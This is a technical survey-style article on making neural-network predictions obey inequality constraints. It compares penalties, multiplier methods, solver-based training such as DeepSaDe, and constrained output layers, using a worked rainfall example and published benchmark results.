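# Hard inequality constraints on neural-network predictions

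## Output rules and what it means to enforce them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Once fitted to past data, it can forecast rainfall, blood sugar or the path of a nearby car. Experts often know limits that a correct forecast must respect. For example, rainfall cannot be negative, a part cannot exceed its whole, and a vehicle cannot turn more tightly than its steering allows. An ordinary network has no such limits built in, and it occasionally forecasts something impossible. Researchers have developed methods that write these limits as inequalities and attach them to the network. Some methods only discourage predictions that break the limits, while others make such predictions impossible by construction. A limit enforced by construction is called a hard constraint.

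One reason to enforce output rules is a shortage of data. Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving*, point out that labelled data on critical situations are scarce because collecting them is expensive and sometimes raises ethical problems. Existing knowledge, such as the basic laws of physics, can fill some of the gaps in the data.

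### How an accurate network predicts the impossible

*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2024) defines a neuron as a function σ(w·x + b). It multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function σ. A network arranges neurons in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. In Petersen and Zech's definition, the last layer omits σ, so a prediction is a weighted sum plus a constant and can be any real number. The raw output is this number, or list of numbers, before anyone applies a rule to it.

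Training sets the weights and biases. The developer collects m examples, each an input xᵢ with its correct output yᵢ, and picks a loss function L that scores how far a prediction lies from the truth. The squared difference is a common choice. Training then tries to make the average loss small, where f stands for the network:

(1/m) · Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how the average loss would change if each weight or bias rose slightly on its own. Gradient descent then adjusts every weight and bias by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats many thousands of times. Inference is the use of the trained network on new inputs. It succeeds if the expected loss, which is also an average, is low on inputs from outside the training data.

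The average squared error does not take output rules into account. If no rain falls on a dry afternoon, a forecast of −0.02 mm has the same squared error as a forecast of 0.02 mm, though only the negative one is impossible. A forecast can break a rule with very little error when the true value is close to the limit, and in dry weather the true rainfall is exactly at the limit.

Larger networks can still violate the constraints. Universal approximation theorems show that networks with enough neurons can come as close as desired to any target function of a stated kind. Min and Azizan (2024) observe in *HardNet* that closeness alone does not guarantee that a network satisfies the constraints. Even a very close approximation of a target that satisfies them can violate them, most easily where the target barely satisfies them.

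In practice, neural networks often break output rules. Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025) report in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* that skilful weather networks produce negative rainfall. In *Beyond the convexity assumption*, Stoian and Giunchiglia (2025) tested whether networks that generate artificial rows of data, such as patient records, follow rules from simple background knowledge. In 13 of 25 scenarios, more than half of the rows broke at least one rule, and in five scenarios every row did.

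Average error can also hide a worse kind of mistake. *From Prediction to Practice* (Namazi and Shakeri, 2026) examined neural networks and simpler models that forecast blood glucose for people with type 1 diabetes. In simulation, several of the models got the direction of the glucose change wrong in more than 90% of cases when background insulin delivery changed. A limit on each single output would not catch this failure, because the error is in how the forecast responds to a changed input.

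### From an expert's sentence to an inequality

An inequality constraint is a rule of the form g(x, y) ≤ 0, where x is the input, y is the output and g is a function of both. Any "at most" or "at least" rule can be written this way by moving all its terms to one side. Three kinds of rule cover much of what experts want to express.

| Kind of rule | The expert's sentence | As g ≤ 0 |
|---|---|---|
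| Range | Cloud cover is a fraction between 0 and 1. | −y ≤ 0 and y − 1 ≤ 0 |
| Part and whole | Convective rain cannot exceed total rain. | c − t ≤ 0 |
| Ordering | The highest recorded haemoglobin is at least the lowest. | y_low − y_high ≤ 0 |

The feasible set, written C(x), contains the outputs that obey every rule for a given input x. It must contain at least one output. If two rules contradict each other, no method can enforce both, so papers in this field usually state the assumption that C(x) is non-empty.

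All the rules in the table are linear, meaning that they only multiply the outputs by constants and add the results. A set of linear rules can be written as A(x)y ≤ b(x), where A(x) is a matrix of coefficients with one row per rule and b(x) is the list of limits. Many papers call such rules affine. A limit on how sharply a path may bend is not linear in the path's coordinates, so it is harder to enforce.

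In an input-dependent constraint, A(x) and b(x) vary with the input x, so the limits on the output do too. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the example of an electric motor whose available torque may fall as the joint turns faster. If a network predicts torque from the joint's speed, the maximum torque it can be allowed to output depends on that speed. Several older enforcement methods do not handle this because they compute the shape of the feasible set once, before training, and then rely on it.

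A feasible set is convex if the straight line between any two permitted outputs stays inside the set. Linear rules can only produce convex sets, but either/or rules often produce non-convex ones. In one of Stoian and Giunchiglia's examples, a value that exceeds one threshold must also reach a second, higher one, so values between the two are forbidden.

The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the outcomes that could follow from the input. When the feasible set is convex, an average of permitted outcomes is also permitted, so an ideal predictor would obey the rule and any violations come from imperfect fitting. But if the set has a gap, the average can fall in the gap, and even an ideal predictor can break the rule. For example, if half of all drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average path runs into the obstacle.

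### Measuring violations, and two strengths of rule

An output's violation of a rule is max(0, g(x, y)), the amount by which it breaks the rule, or zero if it obeys. When there are several rules, researchers commonly report the largest violation, the mean violation and the number of rules broken. These measures can give quite different impressions. In one of Min and Azizan's experiments, a plain network predicted solutions to optimisation problems with 50 inequality constraints each. On average it broke 12 of the 50, the largest violation was 12.1, and the mean was only 1.1, because the mean includes a zero for every satisfied rule.

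The same experiment shows why a good score needs a violation figure beside it. The task was to make a certain quantity as small as possible. A conventional solver reached −14.28, while the network reached −27.43, which looks like a triumph until one sees that its answers were not allowed. (It also missed all 50 of the equality constraints.)

A soft constraint is a rule that training encourages, usually by adding a penalty to the loss, but that outputs may still break. With a hard constraint, the network is built so that every output obeys the rule, under stated assumptions. Control engineers use these terms a little differently. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* describes a soft constraint as one that a solution may break by an explicit, recorded amount. This suits comfort or tracking goals, while a motor's physical limits stay hard.

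It is easy to make a network satisfy an output rule if nothing else is required of it. Min and Azizan give the example of an output that must stay below 1. A network that always returns the same number below 1 satisfies this rule but is useless. Research on hard constraints aims to guarantee the rule while preserving the network's ability to fit the data.

### What is possible and what is acceptable

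A rule of the form g(x, y) ≤ 0 can describe either what is possible or what people consider acceptable, and the notation does not distinguish the two. For example, a car's top speed and the road's speed limit are both upper bounds on the car's speed, but a forecaster can rule out only speeds above the first, because drivers can break the speed limit.

Logicians have long distinguished what is impossible from what is impermissible. Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* that something impossible must be false, while something impermissible may or may not occur, since people sometimes drive on the wrong side of the road or leave parking fines unpaid.

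Engineers make a similar distinction. *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (2021) contrasts the limited strength of an actuator (the motor or valve that carries out a command) with the temperature limit of a component. The physical system imposes the first whatever the controller does. The system can exceed the second for a while, and the designer is responsible for enforcing it. The word "limit" doesn't show which kind is meant. The same article describes "hard physical limits" whose violation would immediately cause instability or destruction. A system can still cross such a limit, if only once, and a forecast should be able to predict that.

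Forecasts should obey rules about what is possible, while rules about what is acceptable should apply to actions. For example, doctors want a patient's blood glucose to stay between 70 and 180 mg/dL, the consensus thresholds for low and high glucose, but it can leave that range. Namazi and Shakeri evaluate forecasters partly on whether they give early warning of a fall below 70.

Confusing the two kinds of rule is dangerous because it removes bad outcomes from the forecast even though they can still happen. A glucose forecast held above 70 can never show a low that the patient needs to know about. A traffic forecast in which everyone obeys the law leaves a car unprepared for a driver who runs a stop sign. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) discusses this risk. A planner that relies on such a forecast may choose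 an unsafe action because that action looks safe in the predicted future.

Rules about what is acceptable still need enforcing, but outside the prediction step. Manas and colleagues describe planners that impose a minimum following distance, d ≥ d_min, on the vehicle's own trajectory. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise puts predicting possible futures and applying the objectives and constraints used to choose among them into separate stages.

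Whether a rule should be enforced depends on what the output represents. The output can itself be an action, as in *DiffSlack*, where Wang, Fang and Zhang (2026) trained a network to output the path that a car will drive, subject to 200 nonlinear rules on collisions, curvature and the spacing of points along the path. A rule against collisions is appropriate there, but in a forecast of where other cars will go, it would prevent the network from predicting accidents.

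### A rainfall example

One small example can carry the comparison between methods. Weather forecasters distinguish total rain, t, from convective rain, c, the part that falls from rising columns of warm air, as in showers and thunderstorms. Moldovan and colleagues found that an earlier version of their model often forecast more convective rain than total rain. The rule is

0 ≤ c ≤ t

and it is plainly a rule about the possible. It consists of two linear inequalities, −c ≤ 0 and c − t ≤ 0. Together they imply that t cannot be negative either, so nobody has to write that down separately. In the form Ay ≤ b, with y = (t, c), the rows of A are (0, −1) and (−1, 1), and both entries of b are zero. The ceiling on c does move, but it moves with the other output and not with the input, so A and b stay constant. On a graph with t along the horizontal axis and c along the vertical, the feasible set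 is the wedge between the horizontal axis and the diagonal c = t. It is convex.

Suppose the network's raw output is (t, c) = (2, 3), in millimetres, and the truth turns out to be (2, 1.5). The total is right and the convective part is too high. The raw error, measured as the straight-line distance to the truth, is 1.5. The rule −c ≤ 0 holds. The rule c − t ≤ 0 fails by 3 − 2, so the violation is 1. (Averaged over the two rules it would be 0.5, with a count of one.)

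Error and violation measure different things. A forecast of (2, 0.1) obeys both rules but has an error of 1.4, hardly better than the raw output. A forecast of (1.5, 1.6) breaks a rule by 0.1 but has an error of only about 0.5. Anyone can compute the violation as soon as the forecast appears, but computing the error requires the rain gauge reading. Any method that repairs (2, 3) at inference can therefore use the rules but not the gauge reading of 1.5.

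Developers can apply an output rule in four ways. They can add a penalty for violations to the loss. They can build the rule into the output layer, so that the network is trained with it in place. They can leave the network unchanged and correct its outputs with a separate filter. Or they can check the trained network, either by trying to prove that it obeys the rule over a whole range of inputs or by testing each output and rejecting those that fail.

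## Teaching the rule during training

The least intrusive way to teach a network a rule is to change how it is trained. This changes the weights, but the finished network runs much like an ordinary one. The guarantees vary from none to satisfying the rule on every input in a stated range, and the strongest can make training hundreds of times slower.

### Penalties

The standard penalty adds λ·max(0, g)² to the loss, where the positive number λ sets the weight given to violations. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) used this form in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* to penalize predicted generator outputs and voltages outside a power grid's limits.

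Suppose a rule caps an output at 10, but a training label is 12, perhaps because a sensor misread. Treat the output y as a number that training can move freely. Above the cap, the loss is

(y − 12)² + λ·(y − 10)²

Its slope, 2(y − 12) + 2λ(y − 10), is zero at

y = (12 + 10λ) / (1 + λ)

The remaining violation is 2/(1 + λ). With λ = 9 the output settles at 10.2, a violation of 0.2, and with λ = 99 it settles at 10.02. No finite λ brings it down to 10, because the slope of the squared penalty shrinks to zero as y approaches the cap, while the squared error still has a slope of −4 there. An unsquared penalty, λ·max(0, y − 10), keeps a slope of λ right up to the cap, so any λ of 4 or more would hold y at exactly 10. But that threshold depends on this one label. In a real network all the examples share the same weights, and nobody knows the right threshold in advance.

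If every label obeys the rule, the error and the penalty no longer conflict in this way. Suppose the network forecasts rainfall of (2, 3) during training, when the true value is (2, 1.5). The squared error and the penalty both pull the convective part c down. The penalty also pushes the total t up, because raising t is another way to satisfy c ≤ t. The total was already correct, so the squared error then pulls it back down. If the network makes the same forecast after training, the penalty has no effect, because the loss isn't used at inference. The network outputs (2, 3), which violates the rule by 1.

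### Multipliers that adjust the penalty

Multiplier methods adjust λ during training, so the developer doesn't have to search for it. They add λ·g to the loss and, after each step, replace λ with max(0, λ + η·g), where η is a small step size. This increases λ while the output breaks the rule and decreases it when the output satisfies the rule with room to spare. In the example with the cap, the best output for a given λ is y = 12 − λ/2, so λ rises until it reaches 4 and y meets the cap of 10.

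According to *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026), this alternation is the standard multiplier scheme in constrained deep learning. A variant called the augmented Lagrangian adds a squared penalty, which stabilises the process.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers should prefer such methods to fixed weights whenever a requirement is non-negotiable. They criticize adding c·g to the loss with a constant c, because this rewards an output for moving further below the limit even when it already obeys. With c = 4, a label of 6 and a cap of 10, the loss would be lowest at 4, even though 6 matches the label and obeys the cap. They exempt penalties on the violation alone, such as max(0, g)², from this criticism.

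In one test, a classifier had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. None of 20 fixed weights, spanning six orders of magnitude, came within a percentage point of the target. When the same 20 values served as step sizes for a multiplier, 15 did. The multiplier gave 84% accuracy at the target, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest, and made each training run about 5% longer.

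That test constrained a single average, whereas a rule such as c ≤ t has to hold for every forecast separately. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* describes using one multiplier for each rule at each point on a grid of inputs. A new input between the points has no multiplier. *Optimization Learning* (2025) reports that multiplier training can reduce violations substantially, but the resulting network "almost always violates constraints on unseen instances". Min and Azizan also measured violations in penalty-trained networks in their HardNet experiments.

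### Constraint Guided Gradient Descent

Van Baelen and Karsmakers (2022), in *Constraint Guided Gradient Descent*, leave the loss alone and change the training step. If the network obeys all the rules, the step is ordinary gradient descent. If it breaks one, the weights w change by

w ← w − η · (∇L + 1.5 · d · max(ε, ‖∇L‖))

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss and ‖∇L‖ is its length. The unit vector d points away from the region of weights where the network obeys every rule on every training example, so subtracting it moves the weights towards that region. The small number ε keeps the correction from shrinking to zero where the loss is flat.

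The factor 1.5 makes the correction larger than the loss gradient. Even if the two point in exactly opposite directions, their sum points in the correction's direction, with half the length of the loss gradient. At 10.2, where the penalty with λ = 9 settled, the loss gradient is −3.6 and the correction is 5.4, so the sum is 1.8 and the output keeps falling.

Van Baelen and Karsmakers prove that the weights converge to the rule-obeying region or its edge under three conditions. First, the gradient of the loss must change gradually, and ordinary gradient descent on that loss must converge. Second, the vector d must lie along the shortest path to the region. Third, the step sizes must shrink suitably, and the theorem establishes that a suitable sequence exists. These conditions are hard to meet in a real network. The shortest path through the space of all the weights is hard to find, though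 the proof does not strictly need it. The networks in the experiments also used max(0, ·) in their neurons, and its kink breaks the smoothness condition. The theorem is better read as an explanation of why the method tends to work than as a guarantee for those networks.

Even when the theorem applies, it covers only the training examples. Those examples alone define the region, so a network can satisfy the rules at all of them and break a rule at an input between them.

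The two experiments were small, with 200 training examples each and four runs per method. One network predicted the next day's lowest and highest temperatures, subject to upper and lower bounds and the rule that the lowest cannot exceed the highest. The other predicted a family's expenses. Its rules required total food spending to be above the sum of three food categories, and all spending to be below income. The table gives the average squared error and the share of rules that the predictions obeyed.

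| Training method | Temperature: error | Temperature: rules obeyed | Expenses: error | Expenses: rules obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 0.7441 | 74.90% | 0.0012 | 98.69% |
| Penalty | 0.0129 | 99.52% | 0.0066 | 95.87% |
| Constraint Guided Gradient Descent | 0.0079 | 99.96% | 0.0017 | 99.89% |

The large temperature error without rules is due to unlucky starting weights. Van Baelen and Karsmakers note that some of the random starting weights led to a poor network, and the rules seem to have prevented this. The difference in temperature error between their method and the penalty is within the spread of the four runs. The expense results are less favourable to penalties, since the penalised network satisfied fewer rules than the network trained without any. Their own method satisfied the most rules on both tasks but did not reach 100% on either.

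### Penalising the worst case over all inputs

A method that covers unseen inputs has to work with whole ranges of them. For example, if a neuron computes 2a − b, and a and b each lie between 0 and 1, its result must lie between −1 and 2. Repeating this calculation layer by layer gives a range that is guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce, though it is usually much wider than the range of actual outputs.

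Giraud and colleagues used a refined version of this calculation during training. Their networks predict how to run a power grid when demand at each location lies anywhere between 60% and 100% of its nominal value. At each training step, a program computes an upper bound on the worst violation over all those demands, and the loss includes that bound. For networks that predict generator settings, this cut the certified worst violation of the generators' power limits by at least 55%. The worst violation of the generators' voltage limits fell to zero on one of the four test grids, but most violations only shrank.

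If such a bound reaches zero, it proves the rule holds throughout the range. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) uses this to train networks that certify the safety of randomly disturbed systems. Once the loss reaches zero, the certificate is valid.

### DeepSaDe and a guarantee for every input in a box

*DeepSaDe* (Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel, 2023) accepts only networks that provably satisfy the rule. The guarantee covers inputs in which each number lies between its smallest and largest values in the training data. Range calculations like the one above carry these ranges forward to the last layer. If the rule involves an input, such as household income, an extra connection copies that input to the last layer.

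The last layer only multiplies and adds, so the rule becomes a condition on that layer's weights. DeepSaDe passes this condition to a constraint solver, a program that either finds numbers meeting a list of logical and arithmetic conditions or proves that none exist. The weights it chooses must satisfy the rule for every point in the box that reaches the last layer. Among weights that do, the solver looks for ones that match as many training labels as possible to within a set error. It searches close to the previous weights, in the direction given by gradient descent.

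Gradient descent then updates the earlier layers. This changes the last layer's inputs and can invalidate the proof, so DeepSaDe saves candidate networks immediately before this update. It keeps the one that does best on separate validation data.

Trained this way, the rainfall network could not output (2, 3) for any input inside the box. Its weights would determine what it forecasts instead, since many forecasts satisfy c ≤ t. The rule is not guaranteed outside the box, which matters in weather forecasting because a record-breaking day may well have inputs outside the range of the training data.

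Goyal and colleagues ran tests on five tasks. The results below are squared error for household spending, where lower is better, and the percentage of fully correct predictions for the other four.

| Task and rule | DeepSaDe | Comparison | Training time, DeepSaDe and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household spending: total within income, going out within 5% of income | 38.4 | 30.5 (penalty) | 28 hours, 4 minutes |
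| Loans: refuse applicants with low pay and no credit history | 80.0% | 80.2% (penalty) | 7 minutes, 45 seconds |
| Music genre: the Beatles are rock or pop | 80.1% | 82.5% (better of two penalties) | 110 minutes, 2 minutes |
| Four handwritten digits: predicted labels sum to more than 10 | 6.6% | 23.9% (no rule) | 63 hours, 54 minutes |
| Sushi preferences: the ranking is coherent | 11.1% | 4.1% (penalty) | 5 hours, 5 minutes |

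DeepSaDe obeyed the rules in every prediction. The penalised spending network obeyed them in 93.5% of cases, but that figure overstates how reliably it does so. Goyal and colleagues used a verification tool to search close to each example for inputs whose predictions broke the rules, and found one for 97% of the examples. On the loan task, the penalised networks broke no rule on any example, but a few such inputs still existed nearby.

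DeepSaDe's loss of accuracy was negligible for loans and severe for handwritten digits. On the sushi task, it did better than a network trained with a penalty large enough to enforce the rule. DeepSaDe took 10 to 500 times as long to train as the comparison networks.

The spending task also shows that a guarantee cannot fix a rule that the true values break. Of the 41,417 households, 35,317 break at least one of the two rules. People can spend more than 5% of their income on going out, so a network held to that limit can never predict what most of these households actually did. Goyal and colleagues measured error only on examples whose true values obey the rules, so the table leaves out these errors.

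### Successors to DeepSaDe

*SMLE* (Francobaldi and Lombardi, 2024) reduces the solver's work by adding two small auxiliary models, which set a lower and an upper bound on each number that enters the last layer. The network clips those numbers to the bounds, so the solver needs to consider only the small models and the last layer, however large the rest of the network is. The solver searches for a case that breaks the rule, and training then makes the smallest change to the last layer's weights that fixes it. When the solver proves that no such case remains, the rule holds for every input in a bounded domain. The check is conservative, so it can reject a network that in fact satisfies the rule.

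All the networks in the study reached this guarantee, including those for 25 real time series. For those series, the rules limited the change from one predicted value to the next. The strictest limit was the 90th percentile of past changes, so it ruled out changes as large as the top tenth or so of those that had actually occurred. Francobaldi and Lombardi also tried correcting the training labels first and then training an ordinary network. Even with corrected labels, that network broke the rule in more than half of the test cases on the hardest artificial tasks.

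In 2025 the method was extended to rules that compare two inputs.

*SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) uses it to guarantee, for example, that a prediction never falls when a chosen input rises. The glucose forecasters in Namazi and Shakeri's study lacked a similar guarantee. The solver now searches for pairs of inputs that together break the rule. If it cannot rule out every such pair, it still returns an upper bound on the worst violation.

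No network that Francobaldi and colleagues report broke its rule, though they tested the rising-input rule only on nine artificial curves. In another test, networks had to recognise a handwritten zero even after small changes to every pixel. At the largest change tested, their method provably got 90.6% of images right, against 99.0% for a specialised method that trains for robustness only around the training examples, but their method trained in about half the time. They know of no general methods with full guarantees other than DeepSaDe and SMLE. Neither SMLE nor SMiLE was timed against DeepSaDe, so it is unclear how much faster they are than DeepSaDe.

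### The case for penalties

Penalties are still common, partly because they work with almost any rule. *ENFORCE* (2025) notes that they place no restriction on a rule's complexity and remain a dominant approach in scientific machine learning. A solver needs the rule in a form it can process. Goyal and colleagues could not enforce "stop if an object is in front of the car" on camera images, because finding the object in the pixels is itself a prediction task. A penalty requires only a label for whether an object is present in each training image, which a human can supply.

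Penalties also suit rules that may be wrong. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) points out that a soft rule allows a reasonable compromise when data and background knowledge conflict. The formula (12 + 10λ)/(1 + λ) gives such a compromise by taking a weighted average of the label and the limit. With λ = 1 the output is 11, which is sensible if the expert and the sensor are equally trustworthy. Ramirez and colleagues also recommend penalties for preferences and for quantities with no clear threshold.

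## Output layers that cannot leave the allowed range

DeepSaDe and its successors need a solver because they search for weights that make an ordinary network obey the rule. Changing the output layer gives a simpler guarantee. The network predicts unrestricted numbers, and a fixed formula turns them into an output. If the formula gives a permitted output for any numbers, the rule holds for every input, including inputs unlike the training data, and for every setting of the weights, including the random weights at the start of training. The guarantee requires no proof about the rest of the network.

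The formula stays in place during training. Its slopes therefore matter as much as its range, because gradient descent has to work through it.

### Single ranges

For a limit on one output, standard formulas already exist. In the table, z is the number that the network predicts.

| Formula | Output range | Can it equal the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU: max(0, z) | 0 or more | Yes |
| Softplus: ln(1 + eᶻ) | above 0 | No |
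| Sigmoid: 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) | between 0 and 1 | No |
| Clipped linear: min(1, max(0, z)) | 0 to 1 | Yes |

If s is the output of a sigmoid or a clip to [0, 1], then l + (u − l)·s lies between l and u. Letting l and u vary with the input adds almost no computation, so a motor's torque limit, for example, can change with its speed.

The last column of the table matters for rainfall because a network that ends in softplus forecasts at least a trace of rain every day. If z is −3, softplus gives 0.049 mm, while ReLU gives exactly 0 mm.

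### Shares, orderings and parts of a whole

Softmax turns a network's outputs into shares that add up to one by replacing each output z with eᶻ and dividing by the total. If a network outputs 2, 1 and −1 for rain, snow and hail, softmax gives shares of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. It can never give hail a share of exactly zero. Bekele and D'Oria (2026), in *SLP-ProbHard*, replace the exponential with ReLU, which gives 0.67, 0.33 and 0. This needs a special case when no output is positive, since it would otherwise divide by zero. Hintermüller and Ning (2026), in *Constrained Neural Parameterization for Optimization in Function Spaces*, describe a recursive formula that can also produce every permitted set of shares, including those with zeros.

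A network can keep its outputs in order by predicting the lowest value and then a series of steps, which ReLU keeps from being negative. Each value is the previous one plus a step, so the values can never cross. Bekele and D'Oria used this method for seven levels of river flow, from the flow that a river exceeds 95% of the time to the flow it exceeds 5% of the time. The data covered seven Italian river basins and came from a hydrological model, not from gauges. No forecast had a negative flow or levels in the wrong order. In a separate test with five artificial ordered values, the method had a mean squared error of 5.09, compared with 5.57 for a network that replaced each forbidden output with the nearest permitted one. One drawback is that an error in a low value carries into all the higher ones, because each value is added to the one before it.

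To keep a part from exceeding its whole, the network predicts the total and a fraction, and the output layer multiplies them. For example, convective rain is c = t · min(1, max(0, z)), where t is total rain, which a ReLU keeps from being negative, and z is the network's raw output for the fraction. ECMWF's weather model AIFS uses clipped layers of this kind.

In the running example, the raw output is (2, 3). If the layer treats the 3 as a fraction of the first number, clipping reduces it to 1 and the forecast becomes (2, 2). This removes the violation and lowers the error from 1.5 to 0.5. A sigmoid would instead turn the 3 into 0.953, giving (2, 1.91) and an error of 0.41. The comparison is a little artificial because the network produced the 3 as millimetres, not as a fraction. A network trained with this layer would learn to predict a fraction of 0.75, which gives the true 1.5 mm.

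### Weighted averages of corners

Many rules tie several outputs together in ways that these formulas don't cover. If the rules are linear and the feasible set is bounded, the set is a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners, such as a triangle or a cube. Every point in it is a weighted average of its corners, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. The network can therefore predict one number per corner, use softmax to turn these numbers into weights, and output the weighted average of the corners.

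If total rain could never exceed 10 mm, the feasible set for (t, c) would be a triangle with corners (0, 0), (10, 0) and (10, 10). Weights of 0.8, 0.05 and 0.15 on these corners give the true rainfall, (2, 1.5).

Brosowsky, Dünkel and colleagues proposed this design, which they called ConstraintNet, in *Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks* (2020). The corners can differ between inputs, and the network receives their positions as an extra input. ConstraintNet also handles other shapes for which someone can write a suitable formula, such as a sector of a circle. A non-convex shape can be cut into triangles, with the network choosing among them.

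The main drawback is the number of corners. A box in d dimensions has 2ᵈ corners, so a box for 20 outputs has more than a million. ConstraintNet reduces this number by splitting the outputs into groups whose constraints are independent of each other.

In a 2021 version of *Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks*, Brosowsky, Keck and colleagues tested ConstraintNet on locating the nose and eyes in photographs. One set of constraints kept the nose and both eyes inside a box around the face. Another also required the left eye to be left of the right eye and both eyes to be above the nose. This split the six coordinates into three groups, whose allowed regions have two, three and five corners. A third test located only the nose, inside a triangle. The table gives the squared error summed over the coordinates, with the time for the whole test set in brackets. The projection network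 returns the nearest permitted point.

| Rules | ConstraintNet | Projection | No rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 11.23 (33 s) | 11.99 (65 s) | 17.42 (33 s) |
| Box and relative positions | 9.70 (34 s) | 10.44 (68 s) | 17.42 (33 s) |
| Triangle, nose only | 3.03 (34 s) | 3.30 (296 s) | 8.02 (33 s) |

The comparison between ConstraintNet and the unconstrained network is not quite fair. The test drew boxes and triangles at random from those that contained the true positions, which gave the constrained networks the rough location of the answer. In practice a face detector would supply the box, and the box could be wrong. The comparison with the projection network is more meaningful because both networks received the same information. ConstraintNet was slightly more accurate than the projection network and two to nine times as fast.

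The other test constrained an action rather than a forecast. ConstraintNet learned by trial and error to control the acceleration of a simulated car, which had to follow the vehicle ahead at a gap of two seconds. At each moment, a separate calculation set the lowest and highest safe acceleration, and the network's output was a weighted average of the two.

After a million training steps, ConstraintNet had no crashes in the evaluation drives, while a network without limits crashed in 0.7% of them. Clipping the unconstrained network's output to the safe range also gave a crash rate of zero, so either way of enforcing the limits was enough to prevent crashes. ConstraintNet drove better than the clipped network, with a gap-keeping error of 1.1 against 4.8 and a discomfort score of 0.61 against 1.52. Brosowsky and colleagues note that a crash can still occur in rare cases when another vehicle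 cuts in closely. ConstraintNet guarantees that the chosen acceleration stays within the limits, but whether that acceleration is safe depends on how the limits are calculated.

### Combinations of rays

The actual rainfall rule has no upper limit on the total, so its feasible set is an endless wedge with a single corner at (0, 0). Corner averages cannot describe it, but rays can. A ray is a direction in which one can travel from the corner forever without breaking a rule. The edges of the wedge are the rays (1, 0) and (1, 1), and every permitted forecast is a sum of non-negative multiples of them:

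(t, c) = a·(1, 0) + b·(1, 1)

This gives t = a + b and c = b, so b is the convective rain and a is the rest. The true rainfall has a = 0.5 and b = 1.5.

*Homogeneous Linear Inequality Constraints for Neural Network Activations* (Frerix, Nießner and Cremers, 2019) presents a layer of this kind for rules of the form Ay ≤ 0. The network predicts one number for each ray of the cone of allowed outputs, and the layer multiplies each ray by the absolute value of its number and adds the results. A program finds the rays once, before training, so the rules cannot change with the input. In the worst case, the time needed to find the rays grows exponentially with the number of rules and outputs.

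One test of the layer used images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. Each image was divided into a checkerboard of 16 tiles, which had to be alternately bright and dark on average. Finding the 1,552 rays took less than a second. Each pixel also had to lie between −1 and 1, but a box in 784 dimensions has too many corners to list. Instead, whenever a pixel is out of range, the layer scales all the pixel values toward zero by the same factor. The tile rules still hold after scaling because they have the form Ay ≤ 0, which remains true when y is multiplied by a positive number.

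In one task, the ray network had to find the permitted image closest to a given digit. It processed 59,000 images in 0.46 seconds, while an ordinary network followed by projection took 82 seconds. In a second task, generating new digits, the times were 0.75 and 40 seconds. However, the ray network was less accurate on the first task. Its error was within 9% of the best possible, compared with 1% for projection. Frerix and colleagues had expected projection to do well because the task was itself to compute a projection.

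Their method extends to general linear constraints by combining corners with rays, but having many corners and rays can make the network very large. In a later comparison on planning paths through a corridor, such a network needed 1.87 million weights and biases, 197 times as many as a competing network that needed no corners.

### Stopping at the boundary

The RAYEN layer (Tordesillas, Klemm and colleagues, 2023) works from a single point inside the feasible set. The network predicts a step away from this point. The layer keeps the step unchanged if it stays inside the set, and otherwise shortens it to end on the boundary.

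With (2, 1) as the interior point in the rainfall example, the raw output (2, 3) is a step of 2 mm in c. The rule c ≤ t allows an increase of only 1 mm, so the layer stops at (2, 2), the same result as the clipped fraction.

The choice of interior point affects the result. From (3, 1), the step towards (2, 3) hits the boundary two-thirds of the way, at (2.33, 2.33). The error is then 0.90 instead of 0.50, and the layer changes a total that was correct. During training, the network can adapt to whichever point the developer chooses.

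RAYEN handles any mixture of linear rules and several kinds of curved convex limit, including balls, ellipsoids and cones. For a linear rule, it finds the distance to the boundary by dividing the room left at the interior point by the rate at which the step uses it up. The computation time therefore depends on the number of rules and outputs, not on the number of corners. Enforcing 2,000 linear rules on 10,000 outputs added less than a millisecond per prediction. In the corridor task, RAYEN's paths were less than 1% worse than the best possible ones on the task's objective. Tordesillas and colleagues also used it on a four-legged robot, where it kept the motors within four kinds of torque limit. Without RAYEN, the same kind of walking controller violated all four.

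A later revision of *RAYEN* shows that the layer can handle input-dependent rules if some point is known to obey all the rules with room to spare for every input, because it can use that point throughout. In a test where six linear and two quadratic rules changed with every prediction, the outputs never broke a rule, and the loss was about 6% above the best possible. When no such point is known, the layer has to search for one at each prediction, which can be very slow. Min and Azizan class RAYEN as unable to handle input-dependent rules, on the grounds that each new feasible set needs a new interior point, so the classification depends partly on what counts as handling them.

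### Clamping one output at a time

*How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?* (Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2024) introduces C-DGM, a method for enforcing linear rules. C-DGM goes through the outputs in an order the developer chooses. For each output, it works out the lowest and highest values the rules allow, given the outputs already fixed, and moves the output into that range if necessary.

The value chosen for one output must not leave a later output with no permitted value. C-DGM prevents this by combining constraints before training. For example, 0 ≤ c and c ≤ t together imply 0 ≤ t. The method applies 0 ≤ t before choosing c, so c always has a permitted value.

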